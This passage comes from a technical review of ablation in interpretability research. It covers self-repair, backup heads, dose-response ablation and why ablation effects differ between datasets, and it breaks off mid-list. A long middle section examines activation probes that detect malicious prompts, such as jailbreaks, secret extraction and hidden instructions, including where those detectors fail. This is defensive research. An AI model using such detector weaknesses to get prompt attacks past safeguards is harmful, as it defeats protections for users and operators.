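Removing whole groups of components is more practical. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) did this with an image classifier that has six attention blocks, which combine information from different parts of the image. When they replaced the output of one block at a time with its mean, the six losses in accuracy added up to about 3 points. Replacing all six at once lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, 6.96 times that sum. Some of the extra loss could arise simply because disturbing six blocks together does more damage than disturbing each one separately, whatever the blocks compute. To measure that part, they disturbed all six blocks by the same amounts and kept the disturbances aligned with one another as in the real ablation, but scrambled their content. This lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The other 12.8 points reflect what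 the blocks compute, and the tests of single blocks had missed most of that loss.

### Compensation inside networks

In the e-mail example, removing one copy doesn't change the others. In a deep network, however, later components take the output of earlier ones as input, so removing an early component can change what the later ones do. Language models often lose less performance than expected because later components compensate for the missing one, an effect known as self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described it in the layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

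The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", its raw output score for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than for "John". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, are largely responsible for writing "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

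Gong and colleagues devised a way to find such backups without trying every combination. The researcher supplies a set S of components to remove. For every other component u, the method measures how much the model's output changes when u is ablated with S still in place, and again with S already gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

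Removing a component that is always important has a large effect with or without S, so the effect may grow little when S is removed. Removing a backup has little effect while S is present and a large one afterwards. In the e-mail example, with s₁ as S, removing s₂ changes nothing while s₁ is present but closes the whole gap once s₁ is removed. The number of measurements grows with the number of candidates rather than the number of pairs. A suspected shortcut whose removal changed nothing could serve as S.

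On the GPT-2 sentences, this score ranked the eight known backups above the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best method that looked only at the intact model reached 0.665. A method that measured effects only after removing S reached only 0.758, because it couldn't distinguish heads that had become important from heads that always were. To check that the backups were specific to these three heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal did the most similar damage. With these sets as S, the AUC fell to 0.40. They also removed the three original heads and froze the top eight candidates at their outputs from the intact model, so that the candidates could not compensate. The margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead.

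Gong and colleagues compared the score with direct measurements of repair in twelve further tests covering four kinds of mechanism. The agreement was positive in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. So there is better evidence that the method finds backups in one well-studied circuit than that it detects redundancy in general.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components already counteract an earlier one in the intact model, in proportion to its signal, and that ablating the earlier one only removes this opposition. On this account, the later components are not backups that become active when another fails. Rushing and Nanda had earlier concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

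To test their claim, Ahmad and colleagues needed to remove a signal by degrees. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v is then a dose

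$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 when the neuron keeps its normal value, −1 when it takes the partner's value, and 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron carries no information about which statement is the input. All the usual replacements fall on this scale, but their positions depend on the data. Zeroing a cue stored as 0 or 1 gives a dose of −1 on examples that have the cue and leaves the others at +1. Zeroing a cue stored as −1 or +1 always gives a dose of 0, which is why it did much less damage in the two-cue example.

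In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of its ability to tell the statements apart. They varied the dose on those neurons and measured how much 81 later components contributed to the correct answer. Their proposed law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here own_r is what component r contributes at dose zero, and the slope γ_r is fixed for each component. A component with negative γ_r contributes more as the dose falls, which looks like compensation. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

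These results are evidence against the response changing abruptly once the signal is gone, at least for the components that fit. They don't establish that the response is exactly linear, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, because the doses they predicted lie between those they fitted, and another smooth curve might fit equally well. The main experiment also covers only one task and uses components with readable links to words for truth and falsehood.

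Gong and colleagues' findings fit either account, since a backup's contribution rises after the removal whether it had been inactive or suppressed. In both cases, the effect of ablating one component understates how much the model relied on it. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the measured effect also depends on the dose, which experimenters don't deliberately set. Zeroing the same feature may then be a different dose on the source than on the target, which is one of several reasons why ablation effects differ on unfamiliar data.

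### When removing a feature has an effect

A drop in accuracy after an ablation might come from losing the feature or from disturbing the network at a sensitive point. To distinguish these, Kousar and Zia compared each ablation with a control. The ablation replaces a block's output x with its mean x̄, which adds x̄ − x to the network's activations. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, so the disturbance has the same size and location but loses its relation to what the block computed.

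In the smallest MambaVision model tested, replacing the output of the most damaging single block with the mean lowered accuracy by 1.13 points on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Shuffled disturbances lowered it by 1.29 points on average, so the damage gives no reason to think that the block's content mattered, even though the largest drop is usually taken to identify the most important block. Averaged over all twelve blocks, real and shuffled ablations differed by less than 0.05 points. The same test showed differences in other image classifiers, including DeiT-Small, where the real ablation of a layer lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control.

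Shuffling can be too harsh a control, because it may put large numbers where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision tests with controls that flipped the signs of values in random channels without changing their magnitudes, and got similar results.

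SAE features need an additional control because an autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations perfectly. If a researcher encodes the activations, zeroes a feature and decodes the result, part of the change comes from the imperfect reconstruction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) controlled for this by also running the aircraft classifier on activations that had passed through the autoencoder with no feature zeroed. Sharma also zeroed random features for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the analysis on a network with random weights, because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for such a network.

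A study of a transfer gap needs these controls on both datasets. Any disturbance strong enough to reduce a classifier to guessing will close the gap, as in the 50% rows of the table. A large difference between the effects on the two datasets is therefore informative only if random features or shuffled disturbances of the same size don't also produce one.

The sign of the difference matters as well. Deng and colleagues measured how projecting out a direction changes accuracy in two groups of images, R and U, that differ in an attribute such as sex. Their summary statistic is

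$$\text{AblGap} = |\Delta\text{Acc}_R - \Delta\text{Acc}_U|$$

where each ΔAcc is the accuracy lost in that group. Apart from the absolute value, this is the difference of effects with groups in place of datasets. The largest value they highlight is 55.5 points, for a blond-hair classifier trained with extra weight on the images that an earlier model had misclassified. That figure could mean that the projection cost group R 40 points and gained group U 15.5, in which case the model had been using the direction to classify group R. It could equally mean that group R gained 40 points and group U lost 15.5, so that the direction had been interfering with group R. Deng and colleagues say plainly that their published figure can't distinguish use from interference. In the two-cue example, a difference of +45 closes the gap and a difference of −45 would double it to 90 points, but the absolute value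 is 45 either way.

Even the signed effects would leave some doubt, because BiasFlow computes its direction from the average activations of the two attribute groups. When the attribute is correlated with the label, that direction includes information about the label, and removing the direction can damage the classifier for that reason alone. This is why the projected two-cue classifier was right only 20% of the time.

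Researchers also have to choose which features to ablate, and they usually pick those whose activations best predict the behaviour they are studying. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use a minimal example to show why this can fail. Suppose a model has two internal coordinates that are equal on every ordinary input, and its output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Data from ordinary inputs can't show which coordinate the output depends on. Guo and colleagues also prove more generally that when an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the observed inputs never vary, and nothing else restricts how the model may respond, no statistic computed from those inputs and outputs can determine even the sign of the intervention's effect.

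Guo and colleagues then tested two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a single SAE feature in four language models. One used a linear probe fitted to the feature's activations, and the other used the model's gradient, which gives the change in output for a small change in an activation. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe often predicted no change because it read only the last position in the text. When they asked Gemma-2-9B which language people speak in Turkey, removing the feature with the strongest statistical score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They chose this example after the fact, but on held-out prompts,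 sets of features chosen by gradient also had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation on every task.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes to a feature, so their predictions can be inaccurate for large ones. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. A researcher can therefore use gradients to narrow down which features to test, but still has to remove a feature on both datasets to learn how that changes the accuracy gap.

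## A test case: detectors of malicious prompts

Fomin measured how much the performance of prompt detectors drops on new datasets, listed features suspected of causing the drop, and made several attempts to remove them. The removals barely changed the average score on new datasets, which Fomin attributes to redundancy. The experiments support this explanation less well than they seem to, mainly because of how the suspect features were chosen and where their removal was tested.

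### The probes and their gaps

The study combines 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), attempts to extract a secret, and instructions hidden in e-mails, code or the output of software tools. The harmless ones are ordinary questions, instructions and office e-mails.

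Fomin ran every prompt through a language model and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, these were 4,096 numbers from the last of 32 layers. The probe, a logistic regression, turned them into a probability that the prompt was malicious and flagged the prompt if that probability was above 0.5. This probe's AUC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 under LODO. Across probes on four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

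Each prompt gets one score from a probe trained on other prompts from its dataset and another from a probe trained without that dataset, so this is a held-out-dataset gap. The two scores come from different probes because LODO trains a new one for each dataset it leaves out. A blog post from Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, published by the security company where Fomin works, incorrectly describes the scores as coming from the "same exact model".

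Six datasets came with an official test set, which lets the gap be broken down:

| Type of dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, half malicious | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Mixed, 40% malicious | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Office e-mails, all harmless | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
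| Small mixed set, 37% malicious | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| Mixed, 30% malicious | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different examples of the same dataset, so sampling could account for some of the gap. This matters only for the small mixed set, whose 116 test prompts give a 95% margin of error of about seven points. The other gaps are too large, or the samples too big, for chance to matter much.

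Changing the layer or token position did not remove the problem, and no single setting was best for every dataset. Reading the activations at the last token instead of the end of the user's message raised LODO accuracy on one set of harmful requests from 42.8% to 65.0%, but lowered it on a set of e-mail attacks from 71.4% to 29.1%. On a dataset of instructions hidden in documents, the probe's accuracy was only 7.4% at layer 19, compared with 63.1% at the last layer.

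### How much the source of a prompt gives away

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe could often label a prompt correctly by identifying which dataset it came from. A classifier that scored each prompt only by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would have an AUC of about 0.97 on the whole collection, calculated from the published counts. That is well above the 0.912 that the real probe achieved on datasets it wasn't trained on.

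Fomin used SAE features to train a second classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The features therefore contain information about a prompt's source, but the malicious-prompt detector may not use it. Some of the accuracy also comes from content rather than superficial clues, because prompts that try to extract passwords differ from requests for a meeting summary in content as well as format.

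The largest gap is also hard to explain this way. It occurs on a dataset that is half malicious, so knowing that a prompt came from it doesn't help predict the label. Yet the probe trained with that dataset scores 94.5% on it, while the probe trained without it scores 69.1%. The first probe must have learned something that separates malicious from harmless prompts within the dataset, and the second lacks much of it. That would be a shortcut if it were a quirk of how the malicious prompts were written, but not if it were a kind of attack that the other datasets lack or a local convention about what counts as malicious.

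### The retention metric

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained a separate probe on SAE features from layer 27, the deepest layer with a trained autoencoder available. About 47 of these features were active on an average token. This probe had a pooled LODO AUC of only 0.838, so the feature analysis concerns a different and weaker detector than the one with the 8.4-point gap. Fomin acknowledges that the raw activations were not analyzed in the same way and may contain dataset-specific signals that the SAE features don't reveal.

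Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight in a probe trained without dataset D_i. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio between the two:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

For example, a feature might have a weight of 4 with all the datasets. Leaving out any one dataset might give a weight between 3.6 and 4.2 in most cases, but 0.12 for one particular dataset. The feature's retention is then 0.12/4 = 3%. One feature in the study had this retention, and its weight fell when the half-malicious dataset was left out.

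Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%. By this rule, 14 of the top 50 features (28%) are shortcuts. The password extraction dataset accounts for six of them, two other all-malicious datasets for three and two respectively, and the half-malicious dataset for two.

The share of features that count as shortcuts depends heavily on the cut-off, and also on how many top features are included. Among the same 50 features, 14% are shortcuts at a cut-off of 30% and 56% at a cut-off of 70%. With the cut-off fixed at 50%, the share rises from 25% of the top 20 features to 43% of the top 200. "28% of top features" therefore reasonably describes one setting, but shouldn't be read as a measured property of the detector.

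Fomin divides the shortcuts further by firing ratio, which is how often a feature is active on malicious prompts divided by how often it is active on harmless ones:

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Retention below 50% | 8 ("pure" shortcuts) | 6 ("context-dependent" shortcuts) |
| Retention 50% or more | 13 | 23 |

Pure shortcuts are supposed to identify a dataset directly, as a feature for e-mail signatures would. Context-dependent shortcuts are active across several datasets, but whether they point towards "malicious" depends on which datasets are in the training data. They cause more trouble in practice because a check of firing ratios alone would pass them as good features. However, the split between the two groups depends on the cut-off chosen for the firing ratio. A cut-off of 1.0 gives 3 pure and 11 context-dependent shortcuts, while a cut-off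 of 2.0 gives 13 pure and 1 context-dependent. A low firing ratio also shows only that a feature separates the classes weakly, not that it identifies a dataset.

### What low retention can mean

Retention measures how much a feature's weight depends on one dataset, not whether the feature is misleading. The prompts in the password dataset all include the same instruction to guard a secret. A feature that responds to this instruction would be a shortcut, because a harmless conversation could also begin with it. A feature that responds to the user's attempts to extract the secret would be good evidence of an attack. Both features would lose most of their weight if the password prompts were left out of the training data, because they help the probe on hardly any other dataset.

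The metric can also miss shortcuts. If all the harmless datasets are neatly punctuated, neat punctuation still predicts a harmless prompt when one of them is left out. This feature would have high retention but fail on a dataset of neatly punctuated attacks.

Fomin checked the classification against other statistics. Shortcuts were active much less evenly across the malicious datasets than stable features were (0.146 against 0.454 on a scale where 1 means equal rates everywhere), and they carried less information about the label (0.020 against 0.048 bits). This is good evidence that low-retention features are specific to a few datasets, but it doesn't show whether they reflect an accident of formatting or a type of attack.

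One comparison in an earlier version of the paper counts against the shortcut account. When Fomin read the SAE features at the last token, the share of shortcuts rose from 30% to 46%, but AUC also rose, from 0.867 to 0.904. Fomin describes this as a trade-off between raw performance and generalisation. However, 0.867 is also the LODO baseline in the ablation experiment, so the higher AUC was apparently measured on datasets left out of training too, which would mean that the probe with the larger share of shortcuts generalised better.

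A more modest use of retention is to adjust explanations of single decisions. A feature's contribution to the probe's output is its activation times its weight, z_j w_j. Fomin multiplies this by the feature's retention, r_j, so that features tied to one dataset count for less. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, this changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of the prompts. The features that moved up had an average retention of 0.990 and those that moved down 0.265, but multiplying by retention would produce a difference like this whether or not the new explanations were any better.

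### Removing the shortcuts

Fomin then zeroed the shortcut features, starting with those with the lowest retention, and measured AUC under LODO. The table shows the results for the six datasets that contain both classes.

| Type of dataset | None removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 15 removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in documents, 95% malicious | 0.780 | 0.759 | 0.753 | 0.780 | 0.768 |
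| Jailbreaks, 91% malicious | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| Mixed, half malicious | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| Mixed, 40% malicious | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.877 |
| Small mixed set, 37% malicious | 0.878 | 0.901 | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Mixed, 30% malicious | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Reported average | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.866 |

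The average score hardly changes. The small mixed set gains 2.8 points, mostly from removing the first five features, while the half-malicious set loses 2.4. Removing features six to ten lowers the half-malicious set's score by about two points, removing the next five raises it by about the same amount, and removing the rest lowers it by about two points again. In a similar experiment on a Gemma model from Google, removing 22 shortcuts raised the score by 0.7 points.

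Fomin reports this result inconsistently, but the errors don't change the finding that the effect on the average is very small. In the main text he calls the average a pooled AUC, which would rank all the prompts together, but in an appendix he calls it the mean of the per-dataset AUCs. The appendix must be right, because the six values in the first column average 0.867, whereas the pooled LODO AUC of the SAE probe was 0.838. The last column averages 0.864, so the loss is nearer 0.3 points than 0.1. Fomin also attributes the result in the main text to removing 14 shortcuts, but the table comes from an earlier version of the paper in which "all" means 26.

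Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the missing ones, so the probe can reach its decisions in more than one way. The shortcut analysis is therefore "diagnostic" in that it identifies dataset-dependent features the probe uses, but it does not explain the accuracy gap. Fomin attributes the gap to broader differences between the distributions.

### Why the removals could hardly have closed the gap

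The shortcuts have not been shown to explain the gap, as the paper concludes. The paper's argument from redundancy is weaker, for a reason that follows from its definitions. This objection concerns what the experiment could detect, and nobody has reported the measurements that would confirm it.

Take a feature whose retention is lowest when dataset D_i is left out. The probe that LODO tests on D_i is the very probe that trained without D_i. In that probe the feature's weight is r_j w_j, so zeroing the feature changes the probe's output on a prompt by

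$$-\,r_j\, w_j\, z_j$$

Fomin selected the features because their r_j is small. With the weight of 4 and retention of 0.03 from the earlier example, an activation of 2 adds 8 to the log-odds in the probe trained on D_i, raising the predicted probability that a prompt is malicious from 50% to 99.97%. In the probe trained without D_i, the same activation adds 0.24, raising the probability from 50% to 56%. Zeroing the feature in that second probe therefore can't change the score on D_i much, whether or not another feature carries the same information.

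How far an ablation shrinks the held-out-dataset gap depends on how much accuracy it removes from both the probe trained with D_i and the probe trained without it. Fomin measured the loss only in the probe trained without D_i, where it was bound to be small. The informative experiment is to zero the features in the probe trained with D_i and check whether it loses its advantage. On the half-malicious dataset, for instance, the two probes score 94.5% and 69.1% on raw activations. If removing some set of features lowered the first score to 80% and left the second, the LODO score, unchanged, the gap would fall from 25.4 points to 10.9.

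The choice of average makes the experiment even less sensitive. AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only one class, so the average covers only the six mixed datasets. But at least 11 of the 14 shortcuts depend on datasets that are entirely malicious, and for these the average leaves out the score most relevant to the shortcut account.

This argument is strong for a feature with a retention of 3% but much weaker for one with a retention of 45%, which keeps nearly half its weight. The shortcuts' average retention was 25.1%. Retention can also be negative, when a feature's weight changes sign after a dataset is left out, as happened with 21 of the top 200 features. A feature whose weight goes from 4 to −4 would still have a large effect, and zeroing it could matter a great deal.

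The removals do test whether shortcuts learned from one dataset mislead the probe on another. A probe tested on jailbreaks, for example, was trained on the password prompts, so a shortcut learned from those prompts keeps more of its weight in that probe. If the shortcut misled the probe about jailbreaks, removing it would raise the score. On average, the removals didn't raise scores. The small mixed set may be an exception, since its score rose, but it has only 546 prompts. The loss on the half-malicious set suggests that some "shortcuts" from other datasets were useful there. The experiment is therefore limited evidence against the idea that the probe does badly on new data because these particular features mislead it.

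Marks and colleagues had a clearer success with a similar procedure. According to *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, they found gender-related features in a classifier that generalised wrongly, and corrected its generalisation by setting those features to their mean activation. They intervened in the classifier that relied on the unwanted cue, whereas in Fomin's experiment the probe tested on a dataset had mostly lost the features that depended on that dataset.

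### Is there evidence of redundancy?

Redundancy may still be part of the explanation. If 18 datasets can be told apart with 96.6% accuracy, many features probably carry information about the source, and many would remain after removing 14 or 26 of 131,072. For the same reason, even the probe trained with the dataset might keep its advantage after the removal. That would show only that the removed features were dispensable, and other dataset-specific features could still be responsible for the advantage.

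A simpler possibility is that the shortcuts never contributed much. Fomin measured how much each feature raises the probe's output for malicious prompts relative to harmless ones, and the average was 0.320 for shortcuts and 1.079 for stable features. If these averages describe the top 50 features, the 14 shortcuts among them account for about a tenth of the top 50's total separation (4.5 out of 43.3, in log-odds). Losing that tenth might not change many rankings, even if no other feature compensates.

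What a stable score means also depends on whether Fomin refitted the probes after zeroing the features, which the paper does not specify. If the weights stayed fixed, the remaining features, as already weighted, were enough to keep the ranking much the same. If Fomin retrained the probes, a stable score shows only that a retrained probe could use other features instead. The argument from low retention holds in both cases, because retraining without a feature that had almost no weight will barely change the probe.

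A direct test would remove the shortcuts together with their suspected substitutes, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads in GPT-2.

### Removing information about the source

Fomin also tried projecting out directions in the activations that distinguish the datasets, a broader intervention that avoids selecting features for their low weight. This lowered the score by 1.75 points on average, compared with 0.02 for random directions, so the directions clearly matter to the probe. If information about the source mainly hindered the probe on unfamiliar datasets, removing it should have raised the average instead.

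The average hides large gains on some datasets and large losses on others. We should expect some losses whatever causes the gap. Eleven of the datasets have only one class, so a direction that separates them from the others also partly separates malicious prompts from harmless ones. Projecting it out removes useful information about attacks as well as information about the source. The same thing happened to the two-cue classifier when its estimated shortcut direction included some of the core cue. The gains could come from removing clues that were misleading on those datasets, and the losses from removing clues that were useful, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

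Training methods intended to make classifiers robust across datasets also gave mixed results. Fomin tried one that gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss and another that penalises internal features that reveal which dataset an example came from. In these preliminary experiments, accuracy rose by 13 points on the instructions hidden in documents and fell by 9 on password extraction, and the results varied with the random seed. They provide little evidence that the gap has a single cause that could be removed from all datasets at once.

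### Thresholds as a rival explanation

Some of the lost accuracy may come from a threshold that no longer fits, as in the two-cue example, where a difference in format raised every score. The probe always used a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold for each left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, or from −4.6 to +1.0 in log-odds.

The SAE probe's threshold seems to have been badly wrong for the instructions hidden in documents. The probe ranked these prompts better than the probe on raw activations did, with an AUC of 0.780 compared with about 0.655, but its accuracy was only 26.1%, compared with 63.1%. Since 95% of the dataset is malicious, flagging every prompt would have been more accurate than either probe.

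That imbalance also makes the range of best thresholds look more dramatic than it is. Fomin chose them to maximise F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are malicious with the share of malicious prompts that are flagged. On a dataset that is 95% malicious, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.98, so the best threshold will be very low even if the probabilities are fairly accurate. The small mixed set is better evidence of a real shift. Only 37% of its prompts are malicious, but its best threshold was about 0.01, and using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by eight points.

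The accuracy gap was largest for the half-malicious dataset, at 25.4 points. The best threshold there was 0.73, but using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by less than one point. The probe trained without this dataset was worse at distinguishing its malicious prompts from its harmless ones, so a better threshold would recover very little of the gap.

Datasets with only one class are harder to judge. Accuracy on the password prompts is the share that score above the threshold, and accuracy on the office e-mails is the share that score below it. Lowering the threshold far enough would close the 20.1-point gap on the password prompts, and raising it far enough would close the 16.6-point gap on the e-mails, but no single threshold would close both. Raising the threshold can also make the probe miss many more attempts at extraction. At 0.5, the probe caught 79% of them and wrongly flagged 6.5% of harmless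 prompts. When Fomin raised the threshold until the probe flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts, to match a detector made by Meta, it caught 11.5% of the attempts.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves AUC unchanged, but the LODO figure of 0.912 pools scores from many probes, each tested on a different dataset, and the constant can differ between them. Suppose that malicious prompts score 2 and harmless ones 0 in one dataset, while in an equally large second dataset they score 5 and 3. Each dataset has an AUC of 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because malicious prompts from the first dataset rank below harmless prompts from the second. Some of the 8.4-point drop could come from pooling in this way. Comparing the two probes' AUCs separately within each mixed dataset would remove this effect, and better-placed thresholds could not explain any remaining gap.

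## Why ablation effects differ between datasets

Researchers usually run ablations on familiar data, where they have plenty of labelled examples. The results often don't carry over to new data, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take a fixed classifier and a fixed ablation. For each example (x, y), let e(x, y) be +1 if the ablation turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy that the ablation costs on a dataset D is the average

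$$E_D = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_D}\big[e(x,y)\big]$$

The values of e depend only on the classifier and the ablation, while the dataset determines how often each kind of example occurs. If two datasets contain the same kinds of examples in different proportions, as in the two-cue example, a researcher can predict the ablation's effect on one dataset by reweighting the examples in the other. But if the new dataset contains a kind of example that the familiar one lacks, the familiar data provide no information about e for those examples.

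### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a case of this second type in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let d(j) be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first j brackets in a string of n. The counting rule accepts a string if d(n) = 0. The nesting rule also requires d(j) ≥ 0 for every j, so no bracket closes before it has opened.

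Half the training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like (()), and half satisfied neither, like ((((, so a model could classify them all correctly with either rule. The new test strings, such as ))((, all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in an order that breaks the nesting rule, so only the counting rule accepts them. Li and colleagues scored rejection as correct, so a model that uses the nesting rule gets 100% and one that uses the counting rule gets 0%. That scoring is a convention, because nothing in the training data shows that order matters.

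All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On new strings, 66 scored 0% and 28 scored 90% or more. Another 18 accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would be right only about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished model suppresses it only on familiar data. If so, a component with no visible effect on familiar data determined how these models classified new data.

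Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, using only familiar strings. At the end of a string, some heads consistently gave more attention, or consistently less, to positions where d(j) is negative, which break the nesting rule. They called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, and 68% of those that rejected most of the new strings had a hierarchical head.

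The presence of a head also predicted which rule held-out models had learned, with an AUC of 0.85. The training settings alone predicted it better, with an AUC of 0.95, because the number of layers and the strength of regularisation strongly influence which rule a model learns. But when the held-out models had a combination of settings that none of the other models had, the AUC fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads.

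### Heads that predict a rule and interfere with it

To find out whether the heads carried out the rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This ablation lowered accuracy on the new strings in models with violation-detecting heads, which always attend more to the positions that break the rule. It raised accuracy in models with sign-matching heads, which attend more to those positions only when d(n) is negative and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Both types of head are about equally good signs that a model nests, but the sign-matching heads had been interfering with the rule. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing attention with its average pattern, changed accuracy in the same directions.

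This finding depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on the new strings. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. A researcher with only familiar strings could therefore have predicted the rule but not which models ablation would improve.

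Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6%, or about six strings in a thousand, but it substantially raised or lowered accuracy on new strings. The effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. Because the effects on familiar strings were so small, they varied too little to predict much. In the difference-of-effects formula, E_S is therefore close to zero, and nearly all the change in the gap comes from E_T, which a test on familiar data doesn't measure.

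Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the missing attention patterns on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. A simpler possible explanation is that a model with flattened attention can still count brackets. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, a head that attends equally to all positions computes the average, d(n)/n, which is zero exactly when the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. Counting is enough to classify every familiar string but not the new ones, because ))(( and (()) both average zero. The experiments don't show how much of the effect this accounts for.

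Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb" fit the training data, but only the second gives the right question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Attention to the main clause's auxiliary predicted use of the second rule with an AUC of 0.76. Ablating the heads that attend to it changed the average score on new sentences by less than one point and left accuracy on familiar sentences perfect. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, and don't claim that it is typical.

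Some evidence that ablation effects change comes from GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied it on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using SAE features that respond to particular names. Rewording the prompts left the features' activity much the same but greatly weakened the effect of removing them. By contrast, copying one attention head's output from one prompt into a run with different names reproduced the whole difference between the two runs on the original prompts (1.02 of it) and nearly all of it on the reworded ones (0.96). So the effect of a whole component can carry over to reworded prompts even when the effects of single features in the same model do not.

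### Predicting individual errors from causal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that causal analysis on familiar data can still help a good deal in predicting what a model will do on new data. They tried to predict which answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be wrong after they changed its prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding typos or translating the text.

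Their methods start from an internal variable with a known causal role. To complete the sentence about Mary and John, where only John is named twice, a simple algorithm checks whether the other name came first or second, and then outputs the name in that position. The position is the variable. To locate it in the model, the researchers train a matrix Q that picks out a subspace of the activations. They run the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, and replace the part of the base activations in that subspace with the corresponding part from the source:

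$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}$$

If the subspace carries the position, the model should now output the base prompt's name in the source prompt's position. Training adjusts Q to make this happen as often as possible.

*Counterfactual simulation* uses the subspace to check the model's answer to a new prompt:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activations in the subspace.
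2. Insert them into a run on a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "Anna and Peter went to the park; Anna gave a ball to".
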